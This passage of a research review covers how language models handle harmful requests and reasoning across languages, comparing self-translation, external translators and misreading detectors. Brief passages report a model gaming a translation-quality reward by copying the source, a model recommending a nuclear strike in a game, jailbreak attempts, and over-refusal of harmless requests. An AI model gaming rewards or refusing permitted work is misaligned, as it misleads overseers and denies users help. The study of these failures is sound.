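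A model can also check an answer after drafting it. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, added a self-verification instruction to prompts in ten languages and tested six models. On ordinary harmful requests from the HarmBench set, GPT-4o gave few unsafe answers, and the instruction removed at least 90% of them in every language. Llama 3.1 70B also improved in all ten languages, but by only 22% in Bengali and 30% in Telugu, compared with 89% in German.

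The instruction did not reliably make weaker models safer. Qwen 2.5 7B's unsafe rate fell by 82% in Swahili but more than doubled in English, from 11.5% to about 27.5%. Llama 3.1 8B became less safe in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. Atil and colleagues suggest that such models are not good enough at following the instruction. This is plausible, and it would apply equally to an instruction to think in English.

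They also tried a small classifier that reads the finished answer, a defence that does not depend on the model's own judgement. They trained it only on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to ordinary requests. It caught harmful answers well when users tried tricks to get round refusals, even in models it had not seen. But on other models' answers to ordinary requests, almost half of its alarms were false. Neither of these simple defences worked reliably across all models and languages.

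### Changing only the reasoning language

The instruction to ChatGPT changed several things at once. Two experiments from 2026 come closer to isolating the effect of the reasoning language by giving models the same question and telling them which language to think in. Both concern moral decisions rather than harmful requests and use only languages with plenty of text.

In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) had nine models judge whether the narrator of a personal conflict had behaved badly. Each model read every dilemma in both English and Chinese, and reasoned about it in both languages. In 847 dilemmas from Reddit, switching the reasoning language changed the share of guilty verdicts by an average of 7.16 percentage points, compared with 3.46 for switching the language of the story. The figures were almost the same for a set of 1,048 Chinese dilemmas.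 Models were usually more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese.

When Li and colleagues counted individual verdicts that flipped, changing the reasoning language and changing the dilemma's language had about equal effects in most models, so the reasoning language did not decide twice as many cases. For some models, the language of the Chinese dilemmas mattered more. The twofold difference probably arose because reasoning in Chinese pushes verdicts mostly in one direction, while changing the dilemma's language flips them both ways. The models' moral priorities stayed much the same in both languages, and the main difference was how harshly they judged.

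The experiment has two large confounds. The Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long as the English, so some of the leniency could come from less reflection. The instruction also told models to be native speakers of the language, which may have made them play a role. The size of the effect varied from under 3 points in Claude Sonnet 4 to more than 20 in Baidu's Ernie.

In the other experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a nuclear strike more often when it reasoned in English. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had models advise a fictional country in a board game. The country was already winning, and a nuclear strike would make victory certain with no risk of retaliation. Given an English prompt and told to reason in English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of 30 runs. When told to reason in Japanese instead, it launched in 37%. With a Japanese prompt,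 it launched in 80% of runs when reasoning in English and 7% when reasoning in Japanese.

The instruction to reason in English may itself have raised the launch rate. Without any instruction about language, Claude launched in only 40% of runs with the English prompt. Touchent also found that most of the other models tested launched nearly every time, whatever the language of the prompt. This is a single scenario, and Japan's history with nuclear weapons could well affect how people write about them in Japanese, so the result does not show that Japanese is safer in general. But in this scenario, moving the reasoning into English would clearly remove restraint that the model shows in the user's language.

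### Telling the explanations apart

None of these experiments changes only the language of a single model's safety reasoning while keeping both the harmful request and the answer in Swahili. That comparison is the obvious next step, but the three explanations would still need separate tests.

Researchers could test whether clearer meaning makes the model safer by having a native speaker reword each request in simpler Swahili, without adding any English. If the model then refused more of the harmful requests, poor comprehension was part of the problem. Researchers could also switch reasoning off and supply a correct English translation beside the Swahili. More refusals in that test could come from either clearer meaning or refusal training in English, so the Swahili rewording is more informative.

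The effect of reflection is easier to isolate. A test would compare the model's answers with no reasoning, after reasoning in Swahili, and after reasoning in English for about the same length. If both kinds of reasoning helped equally, the benefit would not depend on using English. If only English helped, the reason could still be that the model reasons better in English on every subject, including maths.

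Separating the effect of refusal training from that general advantage requires changing the training. Krasnodębska and colleagues disabled refusals in Llama 3.1 and retrained it on only English pairs. Someone could retrain a second copy on the same pairs in Polish. If English refusal training explains the benefit of an English pivot, the Polish-trained copy should be safer when it reasons in Polish than in English, even though it still knows English better. If it were still safer in English, the benefit would have to come from something else, such as better comprehension or reasoning.

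All these tests also need harmless requests, to catch over-refusal, and a check that the model understood the question. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) uses comprehension questions and a review of the answers to separate real refusals from cases where a model misunderstood or could not write a useful reply.

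## The model's own translation compared with an external translator

A dedicated translation system may give a model better English to reason from than the model can produce itself. Most comparisons of self-translation and external translation use maths and common-sense questions, which have agreed answers and give a model no reason to refuse.

### Gains that missed the languages most in need

When Etxaniz and colleagues introduced self-translation, they also translated their questions with NLLB-200, Meta's open translator for 200 languages. The five sets of questions ranged from choosing the right ending for a story to school maths. The largest model, the 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's original LLaMA, averaged 43.1 on the original questions, 46.6 with its own translations and 54.2 with NLLB's. Self-translation therefore raised the average by less than a third as much as NLLB's better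 translations did.

Etxaniz and colleagues concluded that the gap between self-translation and external translation narrows as models grow, so stronger models might not need an external translator. Their results support this for XGLM, a family of models built to be multilingual, where NLLB's lead shrank from 3.3 points in the smallest model to under two in the largest. The LLaMA family showed no such trend, with leads of 7.3, 6.6 and 7.6 points. LLaMA was trained mostly on English, and a larger version did not translate every language better. On the story questions, its COMET score for translations from Hindi rose from 68 to 82 between the smallest and largest versions, but its score for Telugu stayed at about 50.

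The largest LLaMA's results on the story questions show who benefited. Each question offers two endings, so guessing would score about 50.

| Language | Original question | LLaMA's own translation | NLLB's translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 70.8 | 74.0 | 71.5 |
| Russian | 66.7 | 71.4 | 73.3 |
| Chinese | 58.6 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| Hindi | 56.7 | 60.2 | 70.0 |
| Telugu | 53.2 | 49.9 | 66.9 |
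| Swahili | 50.6 | 48.9 | 67.0 |

The model did no better than chance on the questions in Swahili, or when it translated them into English itself. With NLLB's translations it got two thirds of them right, so it could do the task and its only problem was its weak Swahili. This is even clearer on the maths questions, where LLaMA solved 5.2% in Swahili, 6.4% after translating them itself and 32.0% with NLLB's translations, compared with 39.6% of the English originals.

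A developer who adopts self-translation to protect Swahili speakers could mistake a lower average unsafe rate for success when only Spanish and Chinese had improved. These tests may also overstate the benefits of translation in general, because people translated the questions from English. Translating such a question back into English is probably easier than translating what a Swahili speaker would write unprompted.

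*Is Translation All You Need?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with chat models. The table gives the scores of ChatGPT (a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5) on school maths problems.

| Where the English came from | Average of ten languages | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT reasoned in English about the original | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.0 |
| ChatGPT restated the problem in English and solved it in the same reply | 62.3 | 65.6 | 27.2 |
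| ChatGPT translated the problem in a separate call | 70.2 | 75.2 | 42.8 |
| NLLB | 61.0 | 61.2 | 55.2 |
| Google Translate | 73.9 | 73.6 | 67.2 |

By this point a language model could beat NLLB as its own translator in every one of the ten languages except Telugu. In Swahili it did about as well as Google Translate, with a difference of 1.6 points, or four questions out of 250. But in Telugu it scored 24 points higher with Google's translations than with its own. Models trained mostly on English also still showed the older pattern. Llama 2 70B solved 4.8% of the Telugu problems from its own translations and 50.8% from Google's.

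The second and third rows use the same model, with the same language skills, but the separate call, a replacing pivot, did much better. The prompts also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that a model translates more carefully when translation is a dedicated step.

Replacing the user's words with a translation has a drawback that does not show up in tests on maths problems. Liu and colleagues also took up to 100 real user requests in each of ten languages and compared answers to the originals with answers to Google's translations, using GPT-4o as the judge. Llama 2 did better with the translations in every language, but ChatGPT did better with the originals in Japanese, Chinese and Spanish. Depending on the language, GPT-4o classed 30% to 74% of the requests as needing local cultural knowledge, some of which a translation can easily lose. Once a model knows a language well,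 even a good external translation may make its answers worse.

### Translation into English in 2026

All of these models are now old, and language models have since become much better translators. *Nsanku* (2026), a study of Ghanaian languages, cites an earlier test in which the 2023 version of ChatGPT beat NLLB in 47% of high-resource languages but only 6% of low-resource ones.

A more recent paper, *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), tested two commercial translators and several language models in May and June 2026 on sentences about the COVID-19 pandemic in 36 languages. The table gives ChrF++ scores for translation into English.

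| Source language | Google | Microsoft | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nepali | 74.4 | 72.0 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 69.8 |
| Bengali | 71.9 | 68.8 | 70.8 | 70.2 | 68.4 |
| Swahili | 68.1 | 64.0 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 62.2 |
| Amharic | 61.0 | 57.5 | 60.7 | 61.1 | 56.1 |
| Sorani Kurdish | 57.1 | 56.5 | 49.5 | 60.7 | 53.4 |
| Ethiopian Tigrinya | 53.7 | 51.2 | 56.8 | 56.2 | 47.8 |
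| Lingala | 47.9 | 52.2 | 39.1 | 48.9 | 40.1 |

Google, GPT-5.4 and Gemini perform about equally in Swahili. For languages further down the table, the results depend on the combination of model and language. GPT-5.4 is the best of the five in Ethiopian Tigrinya and the worst in both Sorani Kurdish and Lingala, so a developer cannot infer a model's results in one low-resource language from its results in another.

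The best language models are competitive with dedicated systems at translating low-resource languages into English, although Bansal and colleagues conclude that language models are not competitive in these languages. The researchers counted a translation as usable if it passed thresholds on ChrF++ and BLEU, another overlap score. Of about 20 priority languages, most of them low-resource, Gemini passed in 13, Google and Microsoft in 12 each, GPT-5.4 in 10 and Claude in 6. The language models do trail when translating from English, which matters for designs that draft an answer in English and then translate it back. The Gemini and Claude models tested were also small and cheap, so the study probably understates what their developers' best models can do.

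Dialects complicate the choice, because neither Google nor Microsoft indicates which variety of Tigrinya its service supports. Gemini beat both services on the Ethiopian variety and had the highest score on the Eritrean one, but no system's translations from Eritrean Tigrinya were fully usable. No system was even borderline usable for Dinka, a language of South Sudan.

An external service can also change without the developer's knowledge. Google's score for Somali into English was 57.5 in 2023, 37.1 in 2025 and 59.4 in 2026. Any product that passed Somali requests through the service would have become much less reliable in 2025, even if its own model had stayed the same. A developer who runs a fixed copy of an open translator avoids this problem.

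Among open models, dedicated translators still have a clear advantage. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) introduced a family of translators from Meta and compared them with general models on the FLORES+ test. From high-resource languages into English, the older NLLB-200 scored 63.5 on ChrF++, between Llama 3 70B (64.1) and gpt-oss-120b (62.5). From low-resource languages, it scored 50.9, compared with 44.8 for Llama and 42.9 for gpt-oss. The best of the new translators scored 54.6 with only 3 billion parameters.

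However, FLORES+ suits NLLB. On a newer test with more languages, NLLB-200 scored 32.1 when translating from low-resource languages, and gpt-oss-120b scored 33.6. At least part of the difference arises because NLLB doesn't cover some of those languages, so the researchers had to label the text as a related language. The new 3-billion-parameter translator still scored higher than gpt-oss-120b, at 37.4.

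Alastruey and colleagues also found that general models can often interpret a language that they cannot write. This is encouraging for English pivots, whose first step only requires the model to interpret the user's language. The new translators accept about 1,600 languages, and the team estimates that they can convey the core meaning of most sentences written in over 400 of them, up from about 200 for earlier systems. For many of the added languages, a general model's own translation is not yet a viable option.

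Smaller studies give mixed results. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) found NLLB by far the strongest system it tested and recommends it as the default for low-resource translation. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared nine GPT and DeepSeek models with NLLB in 40 languages and chose GPT-5.2-chat to produce its test material. That comparison covered only translation out of English, and the judge was another GPT model, which might favour the style of other GPT models.

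A developer can also combine the two. For languages with too little text to adapt a model directly, *BYOL* (2026) uses an external translator before and after an English-centred model. According to the paper, language models are also well suited to correcting a translator's drafts, even in languages they translate poorly on their own.

### Whether a better translation gives a better answer

Higher translation scores are useful only if the model then makes better decisions. Huang and colleagues tested whether better translations improved a model's answers before they designed TAPO, their method for training a model to translate before it reasons. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, did only slightly better at maths problems when it first translated them into English than when it reasoned in English about the untranslated problems. It solved many more when given translations by Gemini 2.5 Flash or the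 original English questions.

So an instruction to translate first adds little if the translation is poor. Among individual problems that the model solved more than 90% of the time in English, better translations also went with higher solve rates in other languages, with a correlation of 0.58.

TAPO is designed to improve the translation itself. It builds on GRPO but gives each attempt at a problem one reward for translation quality and another for a correct final answer. Adding the two rewards together can punish good reasoning. If all eight attempts are correct, their rewards differ only in the translation score, so training discourages sound reasoning that followed a mediocre translation. When Huang and colleagues added the rewards, about 30% of attempts received a training signal in the wrong direction.

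They therefore score the two parts of each attempt separately. For each reward they compute an advantage, which is the attempt's reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The reasoning text receives only the answer's advantage, *A*(answer). The translation text receives a mixture:

0.25 × *A*(translation) + 0.75 × *A*(answer)

The larger weight on the answer discourages translations that score well but do not help solve the problem. The table gives the results for Qwen in Swahili. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the translations from 0 to 100, where 33 means a flawed translation with significant issues.

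| Training | Swahili maths problems solved (%) | Quality of the translations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 7.7 |
| Reward for the answer only | 40.9 | 19.9 |
| Answer, plus translation scored by ChrF++ | 49.0 | 29.3 |
| Answer, plus translation scored by xCOMET | 45.3 | 0.0 |

In Swahili, the translation reward raised the share of solved problems from 40.9% to 49.0%. In Telugu, the other low-resource language in the training set, it added only 1.5 points, and the average over all 11 languages rose by less than one point. Most of the improvement in Swahili came from rewarding correct answers, and even the best version of the model translated badly.

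The last row shows the model trained with xCOMET, a relative of COMET that often gives high scores to a "translation" that only copies the source. The model learned to exploit this, and its Swahili translations became worthless, yet it still solved more problems than the model rewarded only for answers. It cannot have relied on the text between its translation tags, so it must have worked out enough of the meaning from the original Swahili while it reasoned. An auditor who read only the tagged translation would have badly misjudged what the model understood.

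Maths problems are also unusually easy to solve from a bad translation. In the robe problem, the model wrote about bird cages but still answered three, because its translation kept the numbers and the word for "half", which were all it needed. The question about killing mosquitoes has no numbers, and whether it is acceptable depends on one noun. A model could therefore get much better at Swahili maths through self-translation and still make poor safety decisions in Swahili.

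TAPO also makes self-translation more like using an external translator, because its ChrF++ reward requires an English version of every training problem. Dedicated translators learn from this kind of paired text, which low-resource languages lack. A variant of TAPO that scored translations without an English reference reached 46.7% in Swahili, so paired text is helpful but not essential. All of these results come from 3-billion-parameter models, and larger ones may start with much better translations.

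### Detecting toxic messages

The closest large comparison on a safety task is in content moderation, where a system labels other people's messages as toxic or harmless. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta, compared running a small classifier directly on the original message with first translating the message into English for a classifier that supports English. The translators were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B, NLLB and a version of Llama further trained for translation.

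The measure was AUC, the chance that a toxic message gets a higher score than a harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Translation did better in 13 of the 16 languages where the researchers could compare it with direct classifiers that had not been trained on the same dataset the test came from. The exceptions were Levantine Arabic (0.89 with translation, 0.92 without), Hindi (0.44 with, 0.46 without) and Hebrew, where both scored 0.44.

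The count of 13 makes the case for translation look stronger than it is. In six languages, both approaches had an AUC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Four of the 13 wins are in this group (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu). Five of the six languages share a dataset, so the data may be the cause. Translation was better in nine of the other ten languages, sometimes by a lot. In Ukrainian, the AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.85. But all nine, including Portuguese and Thai, are languages with plenty of text. The researchers also reported the best combination of translator and classifier for each language, which gave the translation approach more chances to score well.

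Amharic is the only low-resource language with a strong result. Translation by Llama 3.1 8B gave an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.88 for a classifier trained on the same Amharic dataset. The score is surprisingly high for such a small translator, and it comes from a single dataset.

NLLB was not the best translator for any language. GPT-4o was the best for nine of the 11 languages where translation beat guessing. This is at odds with NLLB's good results in ordinary translation tests, though GPT-4o is strong in most of these 11 languages. Translation tests also commonly use encyclopedic and news sentences, so their rankings may not carry over to insults and slang.

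In one part of the study, Llama 3.1 8B judged messages either in the original language or after translating them into English itself. Translating first improved its accuracy in six of seven low-resource languages. This is direct evidence that a model's own translations can improve its safety decisions even in languages it handles poorly, though the seven probably include some of the languages with doubtful data.

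In six of the seven languages, a small English classifier did better than Llama at judging toxicity from Llama's translations. So, at least for toxicity, the translations often preserved relevant meaning that Llama did not use when judging them. However, the study did not test Llama as a judge on translations by NLLB or GPT-4o, so it can't show how much better Llama would have done with an external translator.

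### When the translator refuses

Language models sometimes refuse to translate harmful text, but dedicated translators seldom do. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) encountered such refusals when preparing unsafe examples in other languages for refusal training, so it used Google Cloud's translator for all the unsafe text.

In self-translation, a refusal to translate stops a harmful request before the model has considered an answer, which is a safe outcome, though an accidental one. In a moderation system, the same refusal gives the classifier an apology instead of the original insult, so it has nothing toxic to detect. *Translate, then Detect* found that training Llama further on translation lowered its refusal rate in every language. In a manually checked sample of texts that the original model had refused, covering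 five languages, the retrained model translated every one. The same training improved toxicity detection in 11 of 17 languages, mostly high-resource ones, but could make it worse in low-resource languages.

Harmless text can also trigger refusals. Bansal and colleagues found that OpenAI's content filters wrongly blocked some of the pandemic sentences. Liu and colleagues found that ChatGPT declined 26.4% of requests to summarize news articles when the prompt told it to restate the request in English first. This problem did not occur with any of their other prompts. An English pivot can therefore cause over-refusal without any translation error.

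### The missing safety comparison

None of these studies compares one model's decisions to refuse or answer the same requests when it uses its own translations and when it uses an external translator's. The maths studies compared the two sources of translation but did not test safety decisions, and the toxicity study had a model judge only its own translations. Experiments that insert correct translations into a model's reasoning trace are related, but they show the effect of a perfect translation, which no available translator can guarantee.

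The experiment would start with harmful and harmless requests written by native speakers, since requests translated from English may be too easy to translate back. It should include languages where the model's own translation is about as good as the external one, such as Swahili for GPT-5.4, and languages where it is much worse, such as Lingala. A professional translator would also put every request into English. The same model would then answer each request four times, working from:

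- the source text alone
- its own translation
- the external translator's version
- the professional translation

Each English version should replace the source text and go into a new conversation, with nothing to indicate who translated it. The model should answer in the same language every time, because the language of the answer also affects safety. A second round could keep the source text beside each translation, to test whether the model uses the source to recover from translation errors. Researchers should separately count refusals during the translation call.

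Subtracting the unsafe rate with professional translations from the rate with the model's own translations would measure how much the model's translation errors increase unsafe responses. The same calculation for the external translator would measure the effect of its errors, and repeating both comparisons on harmless requests would measure the effects on over-refusal. Giving one model's translations to another would also help show whether a model tends to mistranslate the same requests that it misjudges.

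The test would need more than the 250 questions per language used in the maths studies. Suppose that on 6% of requests only the model's own translation leads to a harmful answer, and on 3% only the external one does, a real difference of three percentage points. With 250 requests the standard error is about 1.9 points, so the result could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 requests it falls to about 0.9, which is enough to detect the difference.

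Speakers of each language should label the answers without translating them first. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* compared automated harm labels for 163 answers in Igbo with labels for translations of the same answers, and the two sets of labels agreed 72.4% of the time. The automated judge marked 46.6% of the originals as harmful but 57.1% of the translations. A scoring error of that size could hide the whole difference between the two translators.

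If the two translators led to equally safe decisions, a developer could choose self-translation because it is simpler. If the external translator were safer only in languages like Lingala, a developer could use it for those languages and let the model translate the rest. If even the professional translation left the unsafe rate as high as the source text did, neither translator would solve the problem, and the developer would do better to work on how the model judges requests and writes its answers.

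## When the model misreads a question, and whether it can tell

A better translation helps only when the model has misread the message, not when it reasons badly or writes a bad answer. The best evidence on how often each failure happens comes from maths and science questions, where a program can check the model's answer against a known correct one. These questions never call for a refusal, so the results show how well models read other languages but do not directly measure safety.

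### How much of the gap comes from misreading

Kang and colleagues measured how much each of the three failures contributes to models' lower scores outside English. They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b and compared ten languages. Their easiest test had 125 school maths problems in each language.

To prevent misreading, the researchers began the model's reasoning trace with a correct English version of the question, introduced by the words "I understand the question as". The model could still see the original question and continued the trace from there. This raised Qwen3-4B's score on the Swahili problems from 29.3% to 88.0%. To remove mistakes in writing the answer, they took the result from the reasoning trace instead of the final reply. This correction alone raised the Swahili score only to 31.7%. Both corrections together raised it to 90.1%.

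The two corrections can overlap, so the credit each one gets depends on which comes first. Kang and colleagues used a Shapley calculation, a method from game theory, to average the credit over both orders. The gap to explain is 67.2 points, the difference between the best score in any language (96.5%, in English) and the Swahili score.

| Source of the gap | Gain if corrected first | Gain if corrected second | Points | Share of the gap |
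|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading the question | 88.0 − 29.3 = 58.7 | 90.1 − 31.7 = 58.4 | 58.55 | 87% |
| Writing the answer | 31.7 − 29.3 = 2.4 | 90.1 − 88.0 = 2.1 | 2.25 | 3% |
| Reasoning | – | – | 6.4 | 10% |

The researchers had no way to correct the reasoning itself, so its 6.4 points are what remains after the other two corrections (67.2 − 58.55 − 2.25) and include anything those corrections missed. In German, where the gap is only 8.5 points, the same calculation attributes about 22% of the gap to misreading and nearly all the rest to "reasoning". Misreading therefore explains most of the gap where the gap is large, but much less of it in a language the model already reads well.

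The pattern held for larger models and for a model from another developer. The table gives scores on the same school problems.

| Model | English | Swahili | Swahili with a correct English version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 | 7.2 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.5 | 29.3 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3 | 61.3 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 95.2 | 73.3 | 92.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 96.0 | 78.7 | 88.8 |

The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scores about the same in English as the 4-billion one, but more than twice as high in Swahili. The larger models' gains in Swahili evidently come mostly from reading the questions better. The result was similar on harder problems. On competition maths, giving Qwen3-4B the correct English version of the questions raised its Swahili score from 28.8% to 50.4%, close to its English score of 53.9%.

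Memory of the original problems probably explains little of the gain. Many of these problems were written in English, so the "correct translation" is the original text, which the model may have seen in training. But Qwen3-4B still reached 85.3% in Swahili with a fresh translation by GPT-4.1.

Kang and colleagues also scored how well five models translate general text into English from each language. They compared this with each model's maths score in that language, divided by its score in its best language, and found a correlation of 0.951. The correlation alone does not show that bad translation causes bad answers, because larger models and languages with more text do better on both measures. Inserting the correct English gives better evidence of cause, because it changes only what the model has to read. The maths results do not establish whether safety scores follow translation quality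 as closely.

### Wrong answers blamed on translation

Another way to find misreadings is to go through the wrong answers. In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) did this for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, which they had reason in English about questions in other languages. On school maths, they attributed 77% of the wrong answers in low-resource languages to translation, and 30% in high-resource ones. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the shares were 44% and 33%. The smaller difference makes sense, because a model can fail a hard physics question for many other reasons.

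One Hindi problem asks how many hours a man spends writing letters. He has five pen pals and stops writing to two of them. The others each send him two letters a week, and he replies in kind. When the model reasoned in English, it took this to mean two letters a week in total and answered two hours. When it reasoned in Hindi, it counted two letters to each friend and correctly answered three. So a model can lose information when it translates a sentence into English, even if it handles that sentence correctly in the original language.

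The shares depend on a judge, GPT-4o mini, which received the question and the English reasoning, was told that the answer was wrong, and was asked whether the model had omitted or mistranslated anything. It was not asked whether that slip had caused the wrong answer, or whether reasoning in the original language would have avoided the error, although the second condition is part of how Saji and colleagues define the problem.

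Native speakers checked 150 of the judge's labels in Hindi, Malayalam and Bengali and agreed with 77% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.54, which is usually considered moderate. The judge's false alarms and misses were about equally common, so the overall share may be roughly right in those three languages even though many individual labels are wrong. No one checked the labels for Swahili or any high-resource language, so the figure of 0.30 depends entirely on GPT-4o mini's labels.

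These figures are also shares of the wrong answers, not of all answers. Saji and colleagues found that English reasoning was usually more accurate despite translation errors, with the largest advantage in low-resource languages. They still conclude that models need to reason well in the user's language.

Newer results suggest that misreading becomes less common as models improve, both in total and as a share of errors. Kang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, gave four models 1,250 school maths problems across ten languages, this time including Yoruba and Zulu. GPT-5.5 then judged which wrong answers showed a serious misunderstanding of the question. Qwen3-4B gave 433 wrong answers, of which 358 (83%) showed one. The much larger gpt-oss-120b gave 142, of which 59 (42%) did.

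### Whether a model notices a misreading

Misreadings often leave traces in the reasoning. In one example that Kang and colleagues collected, Qwen3-1.7B misread a Korean problem about a candle that gets 2 cm shorter every hour, taking the candle for a matchstick and the hours for minutes. It calculated that four hours of burning would remove 480 cm, then wrote that this seemed like a lot and that it might have misunderstood the question. In a Swahili problem, Qwen3-4B took the word for "digits" to mean "periods" and reread the sentence several times without finding the error.

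To test whether such signs are reliable, the researchers labelled a question "understood" if the model answered it correctly on its own, and "not understood" if the model answered it correctly only when given the correct English version. They left out questions that the model got wrong both ways. Over 86% of the remaining questions counted as understood, so a detector that never flagged a misreading would be right that often. They therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of misreadings that a detector flags and the share of understood questions that it doesn't flag.

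Blind guessing would score 50% on this measure. The random baseline scores higher because it uses how often questions in each language were misread in earlier data. If a fifth were misread in a language, it flags a random fifth of the new questions in that language. The table compares this baseline with five detectors. The exam questions are multiple-choice and cover maths, science and engineering.

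| Detector | Qwen3-4B, school maths | gpt-oss-20b, school maths | Qwen3-4B, exam questions | gpt-oss-20b, exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 66.2 | 53.4 | 55.4 | 50.5 |
| The model's own report | 61.6 | 50.7 | 59.3 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini reading the trace | 71.7 | 51.9 | 55.6 | 51.1 |
| The model's average confidence | 77.8 | 70.1 | 64.4 | 52.2 |
| Classifier trained on questions and traces | 85.2 | 66.2 | 59.7 | 61.9 |
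| Probe trained on the internal state | 85.5 | 75.4 | 77.3 | 60.1 |

After reasoning, each model had to report whether it was fully confident that it had understood the problem. On school maths, both models' reports were less accurate than the random baseline, and a developer would have learned more from knowing the question's language.

The probe is a small neural network that uses the model's internal state at the end of the reasoning trace to predict whether the model misread the question. It scored 85.5% on school maths questions answered by Qwen3-4B. The language of the question accounts for some of this. A rule that flagged every Swahili question and no others would score about 72%, by a rough estimate from the published scores. But the probe clearly detects more than the language, so the internal state contains information about misreading that is missing from the model's own report.

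This result does not show that the model is aware of its misreading. The probe learned from hundreds of labelled examples, while the model had to report on itself without any training for the task. The probe may also be detecting signs of a wrong answer in general. It flagged about a fifth of the questions, although the model had misread only about 13%, and about half of the flags were false. On gpt-oss-20b's exam questions, where misreadings are rarer, the probe scored only 60.1%.

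A model's confidence works fairly well as a detector on school maths and needs little training data, but it seems to be least informative in the languages where misreading is most common. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) measured how often a model was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one. For Qwen 2.5 this was 77.6% in high-resource languages and 60.4% in low-resource ones. For Microsoft's Phi it was 63.4% and 50.7%, so Phi's confidence in low-resource languages was barely better than chance.

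Training might improve self-reports. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) trained models to report more accurately whether they knew an answer, using only English trivia questions. Accuracy also improved in Chinese, Korean and Spanish. But all three languages have plenty of text, and knowing a fact is different from having understood a question. A model that misreads *mbu* as "person" may accurately report that it knows the answer to the misread question, without detecting its mistake.

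### Translating only the questions that need it

If a detector can find misreadings, a system can use an external translation only when it needs one. Kang and colleagues call this Selective Translation. The model first answers the question as usual. If the probe predicts a misreading, GPT-4.1 translates the question, and the model starts again with the English translation at the top of its reasoning trace.

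On school maths, this raised Qwen3-4B's average over the ten languages from 81.1% to 88.0% while translating 19.3% of the questions. Translating every question gave 89.4%. In Swahili, the system translated 86.4% of the questions and scored 81.3%, compared with 85.3% for full translation. When the probe used only the first 2,048 tokens of each trace, the average was still 87.6%, which suggests that signs of a misreading appear early.

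The results were weaker elsewhere. On the exam questions, Selective Translation raised Qwen3-4B's average from 72.7% to 74.3%, less than half the gain from translating everything (76.5%). With gpt-oss-20b, it added about one point on school maths and nothing on the exam questions.

Full translation slightly lowered gpt-oss-20b's average on school maths, with drops in Korean, Thai and Bengali among others, even though GPT-4.1 is a good translator. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) found a similar trade-off on a reading test. Translation corrected the most misunderstandings in low-resource languages, but the presence of two languages sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones. A system that translates everything may therefore make some answers worse in languages the model already reads well.

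### Training a model to call a translator

Selective Translation needs a separate probe and a second run. Kang, Kim and Lee instead trained the model itself to decide when to call an external translator, a method they call LUAR (Language Understanding Boundary-aware Reinforcement learning).

The method first identifies which questions the model cannot read reliably. The model attempts each question eight times, four with only the original text and four with a correct English version in the trace. LUAR labels translation "useful" if the share of correct answers is at least 0.5 higher with the English, which means at least two more correct answers, such as three instead of one.

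A first round of training then uses examples of both behaviours, drawn from the model's own correct solutions. In the examples with a translator call, the trace contains a statement that parts of the question are hard to understand, then the call, then reasoning that continues from the English translation. The researchers wrote that statement as a fixed template. Its repetition by the trained model shows that the model has decided to call the translator, but is no evidence that it has noticed anything about its own understanding.

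In the second round, reinforcement learning (GRPO) rewards the model as follows:

- 1.1 for a correct answer with a translator call, if translation was useful for that question
- 1 for a correct answer without a call
- 0.9 for a correct answer with a call that was not useful
- 0 for a wrong answer

The differences in reward are small so that getting the answer right always matters most, but they are needed. When Kang, Kim and Lee rewarded only correct answers, the model called the translator more and more often. When they deducted 0.1 for every call, useful or not, the model learned to avoid the translator.

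Qwen3-4B was trained on maths problems in Arabic, Thai and Swahili, then tested in ten languages on three levels of maths and on the exam questions. Its average score rose from 44.9% to 54.4%, and it called a translator on 20.3% of the questions. Translating every question gave 55.4%, and Selective Translation gave 52.7% while translating 35.5% of them. TAPO, which trains the model to translate better by itself, reached only 45.5% when adapted to the same model.

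Results vary widely between languages, which the averages don't show. The first three columns of figures below are scores on school maths. The last column covers all the tests, but only the questions that the untrained model always failed on its own and always solved when given correct English. It gives the share of those questions on which the trained model called the translator.

| Language | Untrained | LUAR | Everything translated | Translator called when clearly needed |
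|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 32.5 | 89.6 | 84.8 | 98.0% |
| Zulu | 8.0 | 87.2 | 88.5 | 94.3% |
| Yoruba | 8.5 | 56.3 | 78.4 | 61.3% |
| Telugu | 66.7 | 68.0 | 81.9 | 7.7% |
| Bengali | 82.9 | 81.6 | 91.2 | 0% |
| Thai | 83.7 | 85.1 | 90.4 | 0% |

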